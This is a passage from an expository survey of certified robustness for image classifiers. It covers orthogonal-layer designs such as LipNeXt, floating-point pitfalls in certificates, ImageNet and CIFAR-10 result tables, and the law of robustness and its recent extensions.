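Ordinary gradient descent does not keep a matrix orthogonal. The simplest remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss, which increases as the matrix moves further from orthogonality. The penalty only keeps the weights close to orthogonal, so the Lipschitz constant is not exactly 1.

Another approach computes the weights from unrestricted numbers, using a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. One such formula takes any square matrix, subtracts its transpose and applies the matrix exponential. For a two-by-two matrix, the result is a rotation whose angle training can adjust freely. Every training step has to evaluate the formula and differentiate through it, and convolutions often need a Fourier transform as well.

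*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead changes the training step. Each update multiplies the weight matrix by another matrix that is nearly a rotation, so the product stays almost orthogonal. Because the steps are small, the first few terms of a series are enough to compute the multiplier. After each pass through the data, the program replaces every weight matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one.

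This method works for matrices but not for convolution filters, so LipNeXt has no convolutions. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all lengths only if its filter has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, some in each of four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%.

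These guarantees assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found networks whose rounded calculations violate certificates that are correct in exact arithmetic. Someone who controls the weights can obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. To prevent this, Murray bounds the rounding error over the whole ball around the image and allows for it in the certificate. Brau and colleagues note that the power method, a popular way of computing spectral norms, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too large.

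### What these networks achieve

Papers in this area usually report an l2 radius of 36/255, whatever the size of the image. A perturbation of that length could change one number in the image by 36 grey levels and leave the rest unchanged. Spread evenly, it would change each number by 0.65 of a grey level in a CIFAR-10 image, but by only 0.09 in a 224-by-224 colour image.

The table gives results for ImageNet. BRONet is a 2025 design by Lai and colleagues. "Generated images" means the training set included images from a diffusion model.

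| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |

LiResNet was the first network of this kind with useful certificates on ImageNet. The largest LipNeXt has more than 20 times as many parameters as BRONet. It beats BRONet by 3.6 percentage points when neither uses generated images, but by only half a point when BRONet uses them.

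Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained a separate two-billion-parameter network for a radius of 1, which is equivalent to changing every number by 0.66 of a grey level if the network reads 224-by-224 images. It classified 41.0% of unperturbed images correctly and certified 22.4%. LiResNet classified 18.8% correctly and certified 14.2%. Even the 2019 version of smoothing certified more images at this radius, at 37%.

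On CIFAR-10, adding data helped more than adding parameters. AOL (Prach and Lampert, 2022) is an older design with nearly orthogonal layers.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | No perturbation | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
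| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without generated images, quadrupling the parameters raised ordinary accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset. Training the 256-million-parameter network with generated images added raised its certified accuracy by 6.0 points at the smallest radius and 11.6 at the largest.

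### The law of robustness

Hu, Zou and colleagues suspected that certified networks are inaccurate partly because they are too small. They cite a theorem known as the law of robustness, from Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. It concerns functions that fit n training points in d dimensions, where the inputs have a length of about 1 and the labels contain some random noise. If the functions have p adjustable parameters, then with high probability every one of them that fits the labels more closely than the noise should allow has an l2 Lipschitz constant of at least about

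√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely it fits.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training points in 3,072 dimensions. A model with 50,000 parameters has just enough to fit those points, but by the formula, its constant is at least 55. Reducing that lower bound to 1 takes nd parameters, or about 154 million. Fitting noisy data smoothly therefore takes d times as many parameters as just fitting it.

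The theorem assumes that the parameters are not astronomically large and that a slight change in them changes the function only slightly. It also assumes isoperimetry, a form of the concentration of measure described earlier: on nearly all inputs, a function with Lipschitz constant L stays within a few multiples of L/√d of its average. (A mixture of several such distributions is also allowed.)

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are coin flips of +1 and −1:

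1. Choose one function with constant L before seeing the data. Its values bunch around an average, so it cannot be near +1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others. At least one of the two has a probability of no more than about exp(−d/L²).
2. Both labels occur about n/2 times, so the chance that the function fits all n points is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) functions that differ noticeably, ignoring logarithms. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

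Dimension matters because a function of limited sensitivity is almost constant on high-dimensional data. Such a function is very unlikely to fit random labels by chance, so the model needs an enormous number of candidate functions to include one that does.

For random data, the law is close to the best possible. One can store every training input and its label, which takes n(d + 1) numbers, and place a smooth bump of the right sign around each point. Random points in high dimension are far apart, so the bumps don't overlap and can have gentle slopes.

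### Which dimension counts?

The number of pixels cannot be the right value of d for photographs. Copying each pixel into a two-by-two block quadruples the number of inputs but does not make the labels harder to fit smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke hope that a smaller "effective dimension" can replace it, and they show that the law holds with the intrinsic dimension for data on certain curved surfaces. Published estimates of the intrinsic dimension are slightly above 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. But a surface that occupies less space behaves as if it had more dimensions, so these estimates may be too low to use in the law.

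Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with results from MNIST networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained adversarially. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. With an effective dimension of 15 to 150, the law predicts between one million and ten million parameters. If the dimension were taken to be all 784 pixels, it would predict 47 million, and the old rule of one parameter per training example gives 60,000. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative, partly because the experiments measured l-infinity robustness on test images, while the law is about l2 sensitivity and training error.

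For ImageNet, the prediction is too uncertain to be very useful. Bubeck and Sellke estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, using the full collection of 14 million images and an effective dimension about a hundredth of the pixel count. The networks above use the standard training set of about 1.3 million images, which lowers the estimate tenfold. With an effective dimension of 40, the estimate falls further to about 50 million, roughly the size of LiResNet.

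Recent papers have tested how much the law depends on its assumptions. Bubeck and Sellke had shown that three-layer networks with enormous weights can violate it. Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proves that two-layer networks with ReLUs or other piecewise-linear units cannot. With m neurons, their Lipschitz constant L is at least about √(n/m), up to a logarithmic factor. This matches the original law, since each neuron has about d weights. The proof uses the fact that the function's slope can change by at most 2L at each bend, which limits the combined effect of the weights however large they are individually.

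The assumption about the data matters more. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) extends the law to data with heavier tails, but at full strength only for models with at most 61 parameters per training point, reduced by a logarithmic factor. For larger models, the lower bound on the constant drops to about n√d/p. Under this weaker bound, a constant of 1 requires only about 388 parameters per 224-by-224 colour image instead of 150,528. Peter also proves that, for some data and very large models, no stronger guarantee is possible.

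*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) gives a bound of about n^(1/d) that holds for any data distribution on a bounded region. For n = 50,000 points in d = 3,072 dimensions, the bound is 1.004, so it rules out almost nothing. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) obtains a bound of the same order, starting from the gap between training and test error under perturbation.

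Multiplying a classifier's scores by a constant changes L but not the labels. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces L with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. It proves that, under isoperimetry, a classifier with about n parameters that fits noisy labels must have a small average distance, and that a large average distance requires about nd parameters. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the measured distances grew with network width.

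### Too few parameters, poor training or a real conflict?

The law applies only to networks that fit the noise in their training labels. A network can label new images well without fitting that noise, so the law does not rule out a small network that is both robust and accurate. For example, a classifier with a single parameter is both robust and always right on the concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues.

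Lack of capacity nevertheless seems to be part of the explanation on ImageNet. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu and Leino, 2023) observes that the best Lipschitz-limited networks tend to underfit. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1, widening LipNeXt from 64 million to a billion parameters raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Each doubling of the parameters added just under two points, so at that pace reaching 60% would take roughly 100,000 times as many parameters as the billion-parameter network has. The wider networks gained mainly by labelling more images correctly, and the share of correctly labelled images that could be certified hardly changed (57% and 58%). Adding depth stopped helping beyond about 64 layers.

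On CIFAR-10, capacity no longer seems to be the main limit. The 256-million-parameter LipNeXt has over 5,000 parameters per original training image, more than the 3,072 pixel values in each image. The law's hidden constants make this comparison rough, but the gain from generated images also suggests that data was the tighter limit. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's measurement that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about five points of certified accuracy. Hu and Leino gained up to 8.5 points by combining generated images with large extra layers.

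The training objective also matters. The standard GloRo loss separates the correct class from only its nearest rival. Hu, Zou and colleagues found that early in training the nearest rival changed from one pass to the next for more than 30% of TinyImageNet images, against about 10% on CIFAR-10, so training against one rival could undo progress against another. Their replacement loss, EMMA, separates the correct class from all rivals at once. Other settings determine whether a network performs better at small or large radii. AOL certifies more CIFAR-10 images at 108/255 than either LipNeXt network trained without generated images, but it is 10 to 13 points less accurate on unperturbed images.

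A similar trade-off appears on ImageNet, where training LipNeXt for a radius of 1 instead of 36/255 lowered its ordinary accuracy from 57.0% to 41.0%. The images themselves are probably not the cause, since a change of 0.66 of a grey level per number would not alter a person's answer, and smoothing with a diffusion model has certified 54.3% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1.

A smoothed classifier also has limited sensitivity in every direction. Brau and colleagues explain that applying Φ⁻¹ to the share of votes for a class gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, where σ is the noise level. So there is almost certainly a function with limited sensitivity and more than twice LipNeXt's certified accuracy at that radius. Nobody knows whether a network of practical size could compute such a function in a single run, or whether training would find it.
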